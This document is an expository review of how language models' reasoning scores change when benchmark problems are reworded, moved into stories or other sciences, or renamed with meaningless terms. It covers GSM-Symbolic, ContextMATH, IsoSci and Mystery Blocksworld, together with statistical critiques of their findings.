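The best-known dispute over such a gap concerns a very mild shift. In *GSM-Symbolic*, first released in 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K school arithmetic set into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions. People reviewed ten versions of each template, and any question that fewer than two models answered correctly went back for another review.

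They tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are some of the results from the full table in the preprint, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), with the score gaps added:

| Model | 100 seeds | New versions, average | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
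| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | −1.5 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |

The paper's own chart of the drops gives different figures, such as 6.2 points for Gemma2-9b-it. The chart measures each drop from the score on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, although only 100 of them have new versions.

Changing only the names made little difference to Gemma2-9b-it's average score, which was 88.6%, but changing only the numbers lowered it to 83.1%. Accuracy also varied across the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for this model. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

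*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova et al., ICLR Blogposts, 2025) objects that chance would produce much of this variation in scores. If a model solves each question with probability 0.791, its scores on tests of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The observed standard deviation for Gemma2-9b-it was 3 points.

The score on the seeds is uncertain too. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the seed score as though the seed score were exact, but 87 right answers out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 79% to 92%. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four differences may result from a copying error. They involve the basic versions of Gemma-7b and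 Llama3-8b, and the table gives each of these models the same score on the new questions as its instruction-tuned version, down to the standard deviation.

Ivanova and colleagues did not have results for individual questions, so they could not use a paired test and may have missed real gaps. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a regression that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change. With 20 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the effect is probably real for some of the eight.

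Harder arithmetic explains part of the gap. In one seed question, Sophie has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't generate the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference equals most of the model's overall gap, but it comes from a single template. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers across the whole set were larger than in the seeds. When they allowed for this, the change in scores was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

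Arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If each problem took four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about 2 points, much less than the 7.9 the model lost.

Different models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's gap disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Llama-3-8B returned many empty answers when Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples, so some of its errors may have had little to do with the problems. For two other models, the only explanation the researchers found was reliance on learned patterns. They tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters or newer than the original study.

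In their reply to Ivanova and colleagues, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner would either always or never solve a simple question, whatever names it contained. Such a model would have zeros for both questions lost and questions gained in the table of pairs above. Gemma2-9b did not, which is evidence of inconsistency, but a model that used the right method and occasionally slipped would also fail to meet this standard, as would most schoolchildren. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much, but they report no scores from pupils.

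### Clauses that should make no difference

The largest drops in the study came from adding an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. On these questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 96% to 77.4%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was significant for every model.

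Later work suggests that ambiguity caused much of this drop. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, because the original questions with added clauses were never released, and this produced 945 usable questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop on them as in the original study. But some clauses could reasonably change the answer, such as a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had been reclassified as two-pointers. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those questions the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

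This is good evidence that the original drop was not simply a failure to reason, though a sample of 117 could be too small to detect a small effect. The filter could also have distorted the result, because a clause that misleads language models may look relevant to GPT-5.5 for the same reason and so be removed from the test. A second model judged 36% of the clauses irrelevant, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drop on its selection was still indistinguishable from zero. At least one of the original mistakes was not a sensible reading of the question, since o1-preview calculated a bill due now at last year's lower prices.

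Filtering can also widen a gap. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of GSM8K questions as well as their details, and reports results for models from 2025 at several levels of filtering. With no filter, GPT-4.1 lost 2.81% and Grok 3 lost 1.09%, which was not significant. With the strictest filter, they lost 12.19% and 13.96%. The filter affected the size of the loss much more than the choice of model did, so a tester should choose the filter before seeing any scores.

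### The "Alice in Wonderland" problems

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer questions and asked each of them many times. In the basic problem, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Three other versions change the numbers, but the answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one.

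They asked each variation at least 30 times with each of several prompts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. Even with 60 attempts per variation, the standard error of a score is at most 6.5 points, so chance cannot explain so large a difference. Average scores were also low, at 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus, 48% for GPT-4 and less than 40% for most other models of the time. Two of the four variations mention the sisters before the brothers, so the numbers are not the only thing that changes.

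Control problems kept the opening sentence and replaced the question. One asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, another how many siblings Alice has, and a third how many girls there are in total. The correct answers were the same four numbers as in the main problem. Models that had scored close to zero on the main problem did well on these, and the large swings in scores mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably see the family from her brother's position. The controls do not explain why the models could do this with some numbers and not with others.

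The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly all the basic variations but did badly on a similar problem about Alice and Bob that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination and tested whether it could produce this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the basic problem. The model's score rose from near zero to near 100% on most variations, but it still failed the problem about Alice and Bob. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, although the experiment does not prove that it did.

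For reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues used less familiar versions and raised the limit on answer length from 2,048 tokens to at least 32,000. One version replaces the siblings with male and female friends who all know each other. The table compares average scores on six variations of it with scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems:

| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
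|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Ordinary models stayed below 20% across the three harder or less familiar versions. The larger reasoning models clearly did better, but most still scored very differently from one variation to another. The distilled Qwen model scored so close to zero that a consistent misreading seems more likely than an unstable skill, but the control problems are all about siblings, so they cannot show which explanation is right. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied little, though contamination may have raised their scores. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their problems lack variety. Repeating a few templates many times gives a precise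 measure of each model's behaviour on them, but does not show how common such failures are elsewhere.

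## The same problem in another subject or story

GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in school problems but kept their stories. A larger shift replaces the story or moves the problem to another subject. The solver then has to interpret the new text and may need different knowledge about the world.

### Competition mathematics told as a story

*From Abstract to Contextual* introduces ContextMATH, a test made of abstract math problems rewritten as stories. The original problems are those from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and the harder part of MATH-500. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the stories and revised its own drafts. Three computer scientists with a background in competitive mathematics then reviewed each story. They reconstructed an abstract problem from the story, compared it with the original, and looked for ambiguities wherever Gemini or GPT-5 failed.

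Scenario grounding, the milder of the test's two shifts, gives every quantity a role in a story but still states each condition directly. Complexity scaling also uses a story but hides some conditions, so the solver has to derive them. Problem 15 of AIME 2025 shows the difference. The solver must count the ordered triples (a, b, c) of positive integers, none greater than 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷, then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000.

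In the grounded version, a, b and c become the outputs of three components in an energy system. No output may exceed 729, which is 3⁶, and the sum of their cubes must be divisible by 2,187, which is 3⁷.

In the complexity-scaled version, three drones each fly a whole number of steps. Each number must be below a threshold that is a power of 3, and the solver learns only that 250 steps are allowed and 2,000 are not. The only power of 3 between those numbers is 729, so that is the threshold. The sum of the cubes of the three numbers must be a multiple of another power of 3. A sum of 1,458 fails and 8,748 succeeds. Since 1,458 = 2 × 3⁶ and 8,748 = 4 × 3⁷, that power is 3⁷. With both values, the solver has recovered the seed.

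The drone problem nearly matches its seed, but the seed allows the value 729, while a number of steps "below" 729 can be at most 728. Read strictly, the drone problem has 873,422 solutions instead of 885,735, and the answer changes from 735 to 422. A model that took "below" literally and did everything else correctly would be marked wrong.

The researchers tested 61 models, 46 of them open and 15 proprietary. These are some of the scores on AIME 2025:

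| Model | Original | Scenario grounding | Complexity scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.0% |

Scenario grounding lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points for both open and proprietary models. Complexity scaling lowered accuracy by 20 points for the proprietary models. The published drop for the open models is 34 points, but the average for the original problems seems to include MATH-500, which has high scores and no complexity-scaled version. On the AIME problems alone, the 42 open models with complete scores lost about 22 points.

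Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the proprietary models tried each one once, so GPT-5's three scores represent 27, 24 and 20 correct answers. A net loss of three problems could easily be chance. Even if GPT-5 lost exactly three and gained none, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.25. The agreement between models is more convincing, since all 15 proprietary models did worse on the grounded version of AIME 2025 than on the original. But they all answered the same 30 stories, so a badly worded story could have lowered every model's score.

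The researchers made two more grounded sets for AIME 2024 to check whether the particular stories mattered. GPT-5 averaged 82.2% across the three sets, compared with 83.3% on the first set and 90.0% on the original problems. The lower score was therefore not caused by one bad set of stories. But the same procedure produced all three sets, so they could share the same kind of fault.

Complexity scaling changes more than the domain, because deriving the hidden conditions adds steps to the solution. o1-mini was also instructed to include plausible but irrelevant details, such as a drone's battery capacity. A useful control would hide the same conditions without a story, for instance by defining M as the power of 3 for which 250 < M ≤ 2,000. If a model did as badly on that version, the story would not be the cause.

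### Getting from the story to the mathematics

The researchers had GPT-5 classify the mistakes that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on stories whose seed problems the same model had solved. About 80% were formulation errors, in which the model set up the wrong mathematics. Calculation and logic errors were much rarer.

The example they give in full suggests that some of these errors came from the stories. In the seed, a side of length 107 from one rectangle and a side of length 184 from another lie on the same straight line. In the story, the rectangles are two platforms, the Alpha Pad (107 metres long and 16 wide) and the Echo Deck (184 metres long and 17 wide). The Alpha Pad's front-right and back-right corners are on a straight track, so its length must run from front to back. The Echo Deck has its two *front* corners on the track. If its length also runs from front to back,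 the side on the track is its width, 17 metres. DeepSeek-R1 read the story this way and found a distance of about 60.5 metres. The answer key gives 104 metres, which requires "length" to mean front to back on one platform and left to right on the other. GPT-5 classified R1's reading as a misinterpretation, although it is more consistent than the answer key's.

The researchers measured formulation separately by asking models to strip away the story and write out only the mathematical problem. o1-mini judged whether the result matched the seed, and its judgements agreed with human ones in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. On average, Qwen3-0.6B got 42.8% of the formulations right, Qwen3-32B 75.0% and GPT-5 81.4%. Stories with harder mathematics were also harder to formulate. GPT-5 scored 90.5% on stories based on MATH-500 problems but 73.3% on those based on AIME 2025.

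In GPT-5's results on AIME 2025, correct formulation is less closely tied to success than the researchers suggest by calling it a prerequisite. The published percentages imply that, across both kinds of story, GPT-5 wrote a correct formulation for 44 of the 60 stories and solved 35 of those (80%). It also solved nine of the 16 stories it formulated incorrectly (56%). It may have left a condition out of its summary of a story but used that condition when solving it, or o1-mini may have misjudged some of the summaries.

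Splitting the job between two models did not help either. Qwen3-14B solved 57.7% of the stories when it read them directly. When a second copy extracted the mathematics and passed only that to the first, the score was 56.2%. When the researchers trained the second copy to extract mathematics from stories, the score fell to 24.6%. They saw no sign of overfitting and concluded that pairs of stories and seeds alone are not enough to teach formulation.

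Ordinary training on stories was more successful. The researchers took 50,000 mathematics problems from another collection, had a model turn them into stories, and trained Qwen3 base models on the problems, the stories or both, for the same number of steps. These are the results for the 14B model:

| Training data | AIME 2024: original | Grounded | Scaled | AIME 2025: original | Grounded | Scaled |
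|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 50.4% | 39.0% | 25.2% | 41.7% | 25.2% | 20.4% |
| Stories | 58.3% | 46.4% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Both | 56.5% | 52.5% | 38.8% | 47.2% | 34.6% | 26.5% |

Training on stories improved the model's results on both the stories and the original problems, so the gap between the original and grounded versions did not shrink. On AIME 2024, the gap was 11.4 points after training on the original problems and 11.9 after training on the stories. Only training on the mixture narrowed it, to 4.0 points on AIME 2024 and 12.6 on AIME 2025. Part of the general improvement may have come from the worked solutions, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for the original problems and Qwen3-32B apparently wrote those for the stories. A filter had also kept only the stories for which Qwen3-32B reached the seed's answer.

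### Pairs of problems from different sciences

A mathematics problem moved into a story usually needs little new knowledge. In science, by contrast, a change of subject brings in new formulas and facts, and a model that fails may simply not know them. Abdaljalil and colleagues designed IsoSci to separate knowledge from reasoning. They write K(q) for the set of facts, formulas and constants needed to solve problem q, and call q and q′ an isomorphic pair if they meet four conditions:

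- The problems belong to different sciences.
- They have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting values into it, or applying a conservation law.
- A one-to-one mapping φ from K(q) to K(q′) exists, and replacing each item k with φ(k) turns the solution of q into the solution of q′.
- K(q) and K(q′) have nothing in common.

To build the pairs, the researchers first collected 2,190 different seeds in physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. Most came from existing tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 96 in earth science. For some of the seeds, Claude then wrote partners in another science, which gave 429 candidate pairs. Finally, three language models rated each pair from 1 to 5 for shared logic, separate knowledge, equal difficulty and completeness. A pair passed if no rating was below 3.5. Of the 217 that passed, the researchers kept 144, spread almost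 evenly over the six combinations of sciences.

The published account of the last stage can't be quite right. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that without Claude, the panel would have rejected one of the 144 pairs. That is impossible under their rule, because removing a judge cannot create a low rating. They may have averaged the ratings instead, which would let some poor pairs through.

They also had two people with PhD-level training rate 50 of the candidates. The two gave the same verdict on 17 of the pairs that the models had accepted, and approved 16 of them. This is reassuring, but the sample is so small that more than a quarter of the accepted pairs could still be faulty.

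All three pairs printed in the paper break at least one of the conditions. In the first, the physics problem asks for the pressure of 2 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in a volume of 49.2 litres. The solver recalls PV = nRT and the constant R, then multiplies and divides to get 1 atmosphere. Its partner asks for the pH of a weak acid with concentration C = 0.10 and dissociation constant Kₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver needs

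pH = −log √(KₐC),

which gives 2.87. Both solutions recall a formula, substitute values and compute, but so do thousands of other exercises. The acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm, and the gas problem needs neither. The paper lists a formula and a constant as the knowledge for the gas problem and only a formula for the acid problem, so no one-to-one mapping between the two lists is possible.

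In the first question of the second pair, water flows at 18 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres in diameter, and the solver must find its speed where the diameter is 3 centimetres. The area grows with the square of the diameter, so the speed is 18 × (2/3)² = 8 metres per second. A solver who forgets to square gets 12, which is one of the multiple-choice options. The other question, about gas diffusing through a membrane, gives the areas directly, so a solver can't make that mistake.

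In the third pair, the "physics" problem is about people's oxygen intake on a treadmill and the chemistry problem is about the concentration of salt solutions. In both, the task is to find the probability that a sample average falls in a given range, which takes the same statistics and no science. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both. This is correct for the treadmill problem, but the answer to the salt problem should be about 0.878.

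### What the gain ratio measures

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study what reasoning adds. They compared five reasoning configurations with standard ones. Two of the comparisons switched the reasoning mode of a single model on and off, and the other three used different models. A gain is a problem that the reasoning configuration solves and the standard one does not. If k₁ is the number of pairs with a gain on one member and k₂ the number with a gain on both, the gain ratio is

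k₁ / (k₁ + k₂).

Across the five comparisons, 69 pairs showed a gain, and in 63 of them (91.3%) only one member improved. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that better reasoning should help with both members of a pair, so they count every one-sided gain as a gain in knowledge. They conclude that reasoning modes mostly help models retrieve facts.

However, the ratio would also be high if the gains had nothing to do with one another. QwQ-32B, for example, gained on 15 seeds and 7 partners when compared with Qwen2.5-72B. If those gains had fallen independently among the 144 pairs, the expected number of pairs with both would be 144 × (15/144) × (7/144), or about 0.7. The same calculation for each comparison gives:

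| Reasoning / standard | Gain on one member | Gain on both | Expected on both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, on / off | 17 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, on / off | 8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 63 | 6 | 1.9 |

If gains were independent, the ratio would be about 97%. The observed ratio is lower because gains occurred together about three times as often as chance predicts. If anything, this suggests a shared benefit from reasoning. The evidence is weak because four of the six pairs come from one comparison, and because gains on both members of a pair would also be common if the standard model tended to fail both members of a difficult pair.

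Many gains may also be one-sided only because the standard model had already solved the other problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning switched off, solved 62.2% of the problems. If it had solved the gas problem and failed the acid problem, switching reasoning on could produce a gain only on the acid problem, even if the improvement was entirely in reasoning. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio can overstate the role of knowledge. A fairer ratio would use only pairs in which the standard model failed both problems.

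It is not clear that turning on reasoning mode helped the models. Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed without it, but missed 20 it had solved. Gemini gained eight and lost nine. The gains could be questions on which the models were nearly undecided, where any change would have altered the answer. The prompt also told every model to think step by step in both modes, so the comparison is between two ways of reasoning and can't show how the models would do without written reasoning.

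The comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini has a different weakness. The reasoning model, o3-mini, solved 16 problems that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, but it got 87 wrong that GPT-4o-mini solved. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that o3-mini is worse at retrieving knowledge, because it also scored lower on MMLU-STEM, a set of fairly easy science questions (60.0% to 79.2%). But it scored higher on the much harder GPQA Diamond (56.1% to 36.9%). A grading fault could produce the same pattern, because the grader extracted a letter from each multiple-choice response and may have missed o3-mini's answers when they were in an unexpected form.

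Missing answers add to the uncertainty. About 23% of model calls across the study's four tests returned no valid answer, mostly because the response hit the length limit. IsoSci was less affected, with 186 invalid answers out of 1,728 in the three main comparisons. However, 174 of these came from Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy rose from about 37% to 54% when the researchers excluded the affected questions. The gain ratio for the three comparisons barely changed, from 95.3% to 94.4%, but a ratio that would be high by chance wouldn't be expected to change much.

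### Moving a word problem to another culture

Knowledge can also affect a problem that needs only everyday arithmetic. Suppose the seed has an American football team score four touchdowns and five field goals, and nothing else. A touchdown is worth 6 points and a field goal 3, so the total is 4 × 6 + 5 × 3 = 39. A version for readers in New Zealand might have a rugby union team score four tries and five penalty goals. A try is worth 5 points and a penalty goal 3, so the answer is 35. The steps are the same, but the model has to know the point values, which neither question gives. A model that answers 39 to the rugby question has probably counted each try as a touchdown.

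The simplest control is to state the values in both questions. If the gap disappears, the model lacked those facts or failed to recall them. If it remains, the gap has another cause. A tester could apply the same control to IsoSci by including the formula and constants in each problem, then checking which of the reasoning mode's gains remain.

Other details are harder to match. A coffee that costs 4 dollars in the seed question should cost several hundred yen in a Japanese version, but the larger numbers may make the arithmetic harder. Keeping the price at 4 yen preserves the arithmetic but makes the story absurd. The tester can avoid this choice by replacing prices with quantities that are plausible in both settings, such as numbers of pupils or hours of travel.

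### When the content supports the wrong answer

A familiar story can affect reasoning even when the solver needs no outside facts. For example, people often accept this invalid argument: all students are readers, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If "write essays" becomes "are professors", people are much less likely to accept the conclusion, although the argument has the same form. Psychologists call this a content effect.

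In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in language models. To avoid contamination, they wrote new problems of three kinds, which they gave to people and to versions of Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

The easiest problems gave a premise such as "puddles are bigger than seas" and asked which of two statements followed from it. People and models did well whether or not the right answer was believable, with no significant difference in accuracy. In the second task, people and models judged whether arguments like the one about students were valid. People and all the models were significantly more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Their main error was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Most were better at judging validity when the conclusion was unbelievable.

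The third task was Peter Wason's card problem. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break it. Most people choose D but pick 3 instead of 7. In a study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, even mathematicians solved problems like this less than half the time.

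People do much better if the cards stand for drinkers. The rule is now that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two problems have the same solution once beer replaces D and 16 replaces 7, but the solver is now looking for someone breaking a rule already in force instead of testing whether a rule is true. Some of the improvement may come from this difference rather than from familiarity.

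In the experiment, participants had to choose exactly two cards. People as a group did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they too did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five the difference was only marginally significant. When people made mistakes, they tended to pick the two cards named in the rule, whereas models more often picked a card like F, which can't break it.

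Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiments don't distinguish. Models may copy mistakes from text written by people, or they may learn to favour believable conclusions because most of the text they have to predict is believable. Worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy a little but did not remove the effect on the harder tasks. The models they tested are several generations old, and the researchers scored their answers without letting them write out any working. The results may not hold for reasoning models, which can restate the premises and check each one.

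Because of this effect, a score gap between a seed and its shifted version can have two opposite causes. A believable right answer in the seed helps the model, and a neutral version removes that help. A version with an unbelievable right answer also pushes the model towards a mistake. Testers of syllogisms separate these causes by including all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. A model that relies on belief will do well on two combinations and badly on the other two, while a model that finds the logic difficult should make errors in all four.

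Other researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from similar experiments. *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?* (2024) reports that replacing words in logic problems, or changing the meaning of logical terms, could badly disrupt models' answers, and concludes that the models did not truly understand logical rules. By that standard, the people in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments would often fail too. Redefining a logical term also changes the problem itself, so an error might come from habit or from misunderstanding the new definition.

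### One logical form in eleven subjects

Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared many more settings in *Disentangling Logic*. They generated 256 logical templates at four levels of difficulty. Claude 3 Opus then put each template into 11 subjects taken from Wikipedia's categories, such as geography, technology and religion, with five versions in each subject. They left out history because a model might know the answer without reasoning. A simple program also made abstract versions by replacing the statements with strings of letters.

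One abstract question gives the rule

(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz

and adds that ybyz is false. What is the value of caunc? It must be false, because otherwise ybyz would be true. In the geography version, land that has undergone uplift or been shaped by powerful erosion has tall, steep mountains. A certain area has no such mountains. Can one determine whether erosion shaped it?

The geography version is harder for reasons unrelated to its logic. Its rule is untrue because erosion also wears mountains down, so a solver who knows some geography has a reason to resist the right answer. The question also differs. In the abstract version, the solver has to give a value, which is "false". In the geography version, the solver has to say whether something can be determined, and a natural answer is "yes", meaning that erosion can be ruled out. A grader expecting "false" might mark that answer wrong.

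Larger models, including those from the Qwen 1.5 and Yi 1.5 families, did better on the abstract questions than on the stories at every level of difficulty. The smallest models did better on the stories or showed a smaller difference. Hua and colleagues conclude that stronger models can apply logical patterns directly, while weaker ones rely on clues in the context. The subject also made a significant difference. Models did best on questions about people and worst on mathematics and philosophy, which the researchers attribute to the abstract reasoning these subjects require.

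Faulty stories may explain part of both results. A model writing a story can change the logic of the template, whereas a program that replaces statements with letters keeps it intact. In a published example from mathematics, the template's last rule ends in a statement that the question then declares false, which lets the solver work backwards. In the story, the rule ends with "there is sufficient information to update the probability distribution", but the question declares a different statement false, that the posterior probability gives an improved estimate. This breaks the chain of inference, so a careful solver should reply that the answer can't be determined. A story about a gymnast uses the same sentence for two different statements in its template, which creates connections that the abstract version lacks.

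Claude 3 Opus checked the stories, and five people reviewed 220 at each level, but these faulty examples remained. Faults like these would lower the scores of strong models the most, because those models could have solved the intended problem.

Hua and colleagues also trained models on 1,280 examples, either abstract or set in stories, and tested them on both kinds. After abstract training, the models did well on abstract questions but struggled with stories, and struggled more as the levels got harder. After training on stories, they improved on both, although at the hardest level one model did slightly worse on stories than after abstract training. GPT-3.5 did about as well after training on a single subject as on a mixture, so variety of subjects does not seem to explain the advantage of stories.

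The test questions used the same templates as the training questions, so models trained on the abstract versions had already practised the logical forms they failed to use in stories. Gick and Holyoak's participants had similar trouble using the fortress story without a hint. Giving the models the mapping as a hint could show whether they had failed to recognise the form or lost track of which sentence stood for which letter.

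## The same problem with meaningless names

Obfuscation is less likely than a new story to change a problem's logic by accident. It is particularly well suited to planning problems, where the solver looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal.

### A planning problem with three blocks

Blocksworld, a standard exercise in planning research, is about stacking blocks on a table:

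> Block B is on top of block C, and block A stands by itself. A hand can hold one block at a time, and it can only take a block with nothing on top of it. How can it put C on top of B?

A planning program represents each situation as a list of facts, called a state. In the starting state, A and C are on the table, B is on C, A and B are clear (nothing is on top of them), and the hand is empty. Any fact not on the list is taken to be false. Three blocks allow only 22 states, counting those in which the hand holds a block, and five blocks allow 866.

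The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack a block from another block, or stack it on another block. Each of these actions has preconditions, the facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. In symbols, action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts it makes false and add(a) the facts it makes true.

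The shortest plan for the example is to unstack B from C, put B down, pick up C and stack C on B. A program called a validator can check this or any other plan. It starts from the first state, tests each action's preconditions and updates the state in turn, then checks whether the final state includes the goal. If the plan left out putting B down, the validator would reject it at the next action, because picking up C requires an empty hand.

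The validator needs no answer key and accepts every plan that works. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-4 used six actions when four would have been enough, because it moved one block unnecessarily. The plan still reached the goal, so it counted as correct. Tests of this kind therefore avoid the faulty answer keys that spoiled some of the story problems.

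### The same action under other names

PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, also has versions with misleading words or random strings in place of the usual names. This is how picking up a block looks in each:

| | Plain names | Misleading names | Random names (first four characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block a | Attack object a | u64y a |
| Must be true before | a is clear; a is on the table; the hand is empty | Province a; planet a; harmony | tv30 a; af9t a; cql4 |
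| Becomes true | The hand is holding a | Pain a | a46z a |
| Becomes false | All three preconditions | All three preconditions | All three preconditions |

In the misleading version, "b craves c" means that b is on top of c. The solution to the three-block problem becomes "feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b."

A classical planner, which searches through states for a path to the goal, compares names only to see whether they are the same. If names are replaced one-to-one throughout, an action's preconditions hold in a state exactly when the renamed preconditions hold in the renamed state, so a plan works exactly when its renamed copy does. Many planners also estimate how far each state is from the goal, but they calculate this from the preconditions and effects too. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that a planner called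 Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in all three versions, taking about a quarter of a second per task on average.

A language model's training text includes a great deal about blocks, tables and hands, so the model can guess that a block has to come off the stack before the one beneath it, even without using the stated rules. When the names are meaningless, it has to rely on those rules. It also has more to keep track of, much as people did in the harder disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

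### From near zero to half

Disguising a problem with unrelated names is a technique from planning research. Drew McDermott created a domain called Mystery, in which vehicles with limited fuel carry cargo, and gave its actions and facts unrelated names. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) renamed Blocksworld in the same way, because language models had already attempted the plain version. The renamed domain is called Mystery Blocksworld.

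Its 600 tasks have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. These are some of the scores from the 2023 and 2024 tests:

| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Plain names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 54.8% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 0 | 56.6% | 19.1% | – |
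| o1-preview | 0 | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

In the final version of their study, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models could not plan by themselves, even in a simple domain, and seemed to rely mainly on pattern matching. Their evidence included GPT-4's low score on the plain tasks and the collapse in performance under new names. Asking GPT-4 to write out the state before and after each action raised its score on the misleading version only to 9%. People did far better than the models, but they were tested only on plain Blocksworld, so it is unknown how much the new names would have slowed them down.

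The first reasoning models did better on the renamed tasks. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3.1 405B had similar scores on the plain tasks, but with misleading names o1-mini's score fell to about a third of its plain score and Llama's fell to almost zero. The larger o1-preview solved more than half of the tasks with misleading names and more than a third of those with random names.

The model o1-preview was still less reliable with random names. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 tasks impossible by adding a contradictory goal, such as having c on d and d on c. With plain names, o1-preview recognised 27% of them as impossible and never called a solvable task impossible. With random names, it recognised 16% and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

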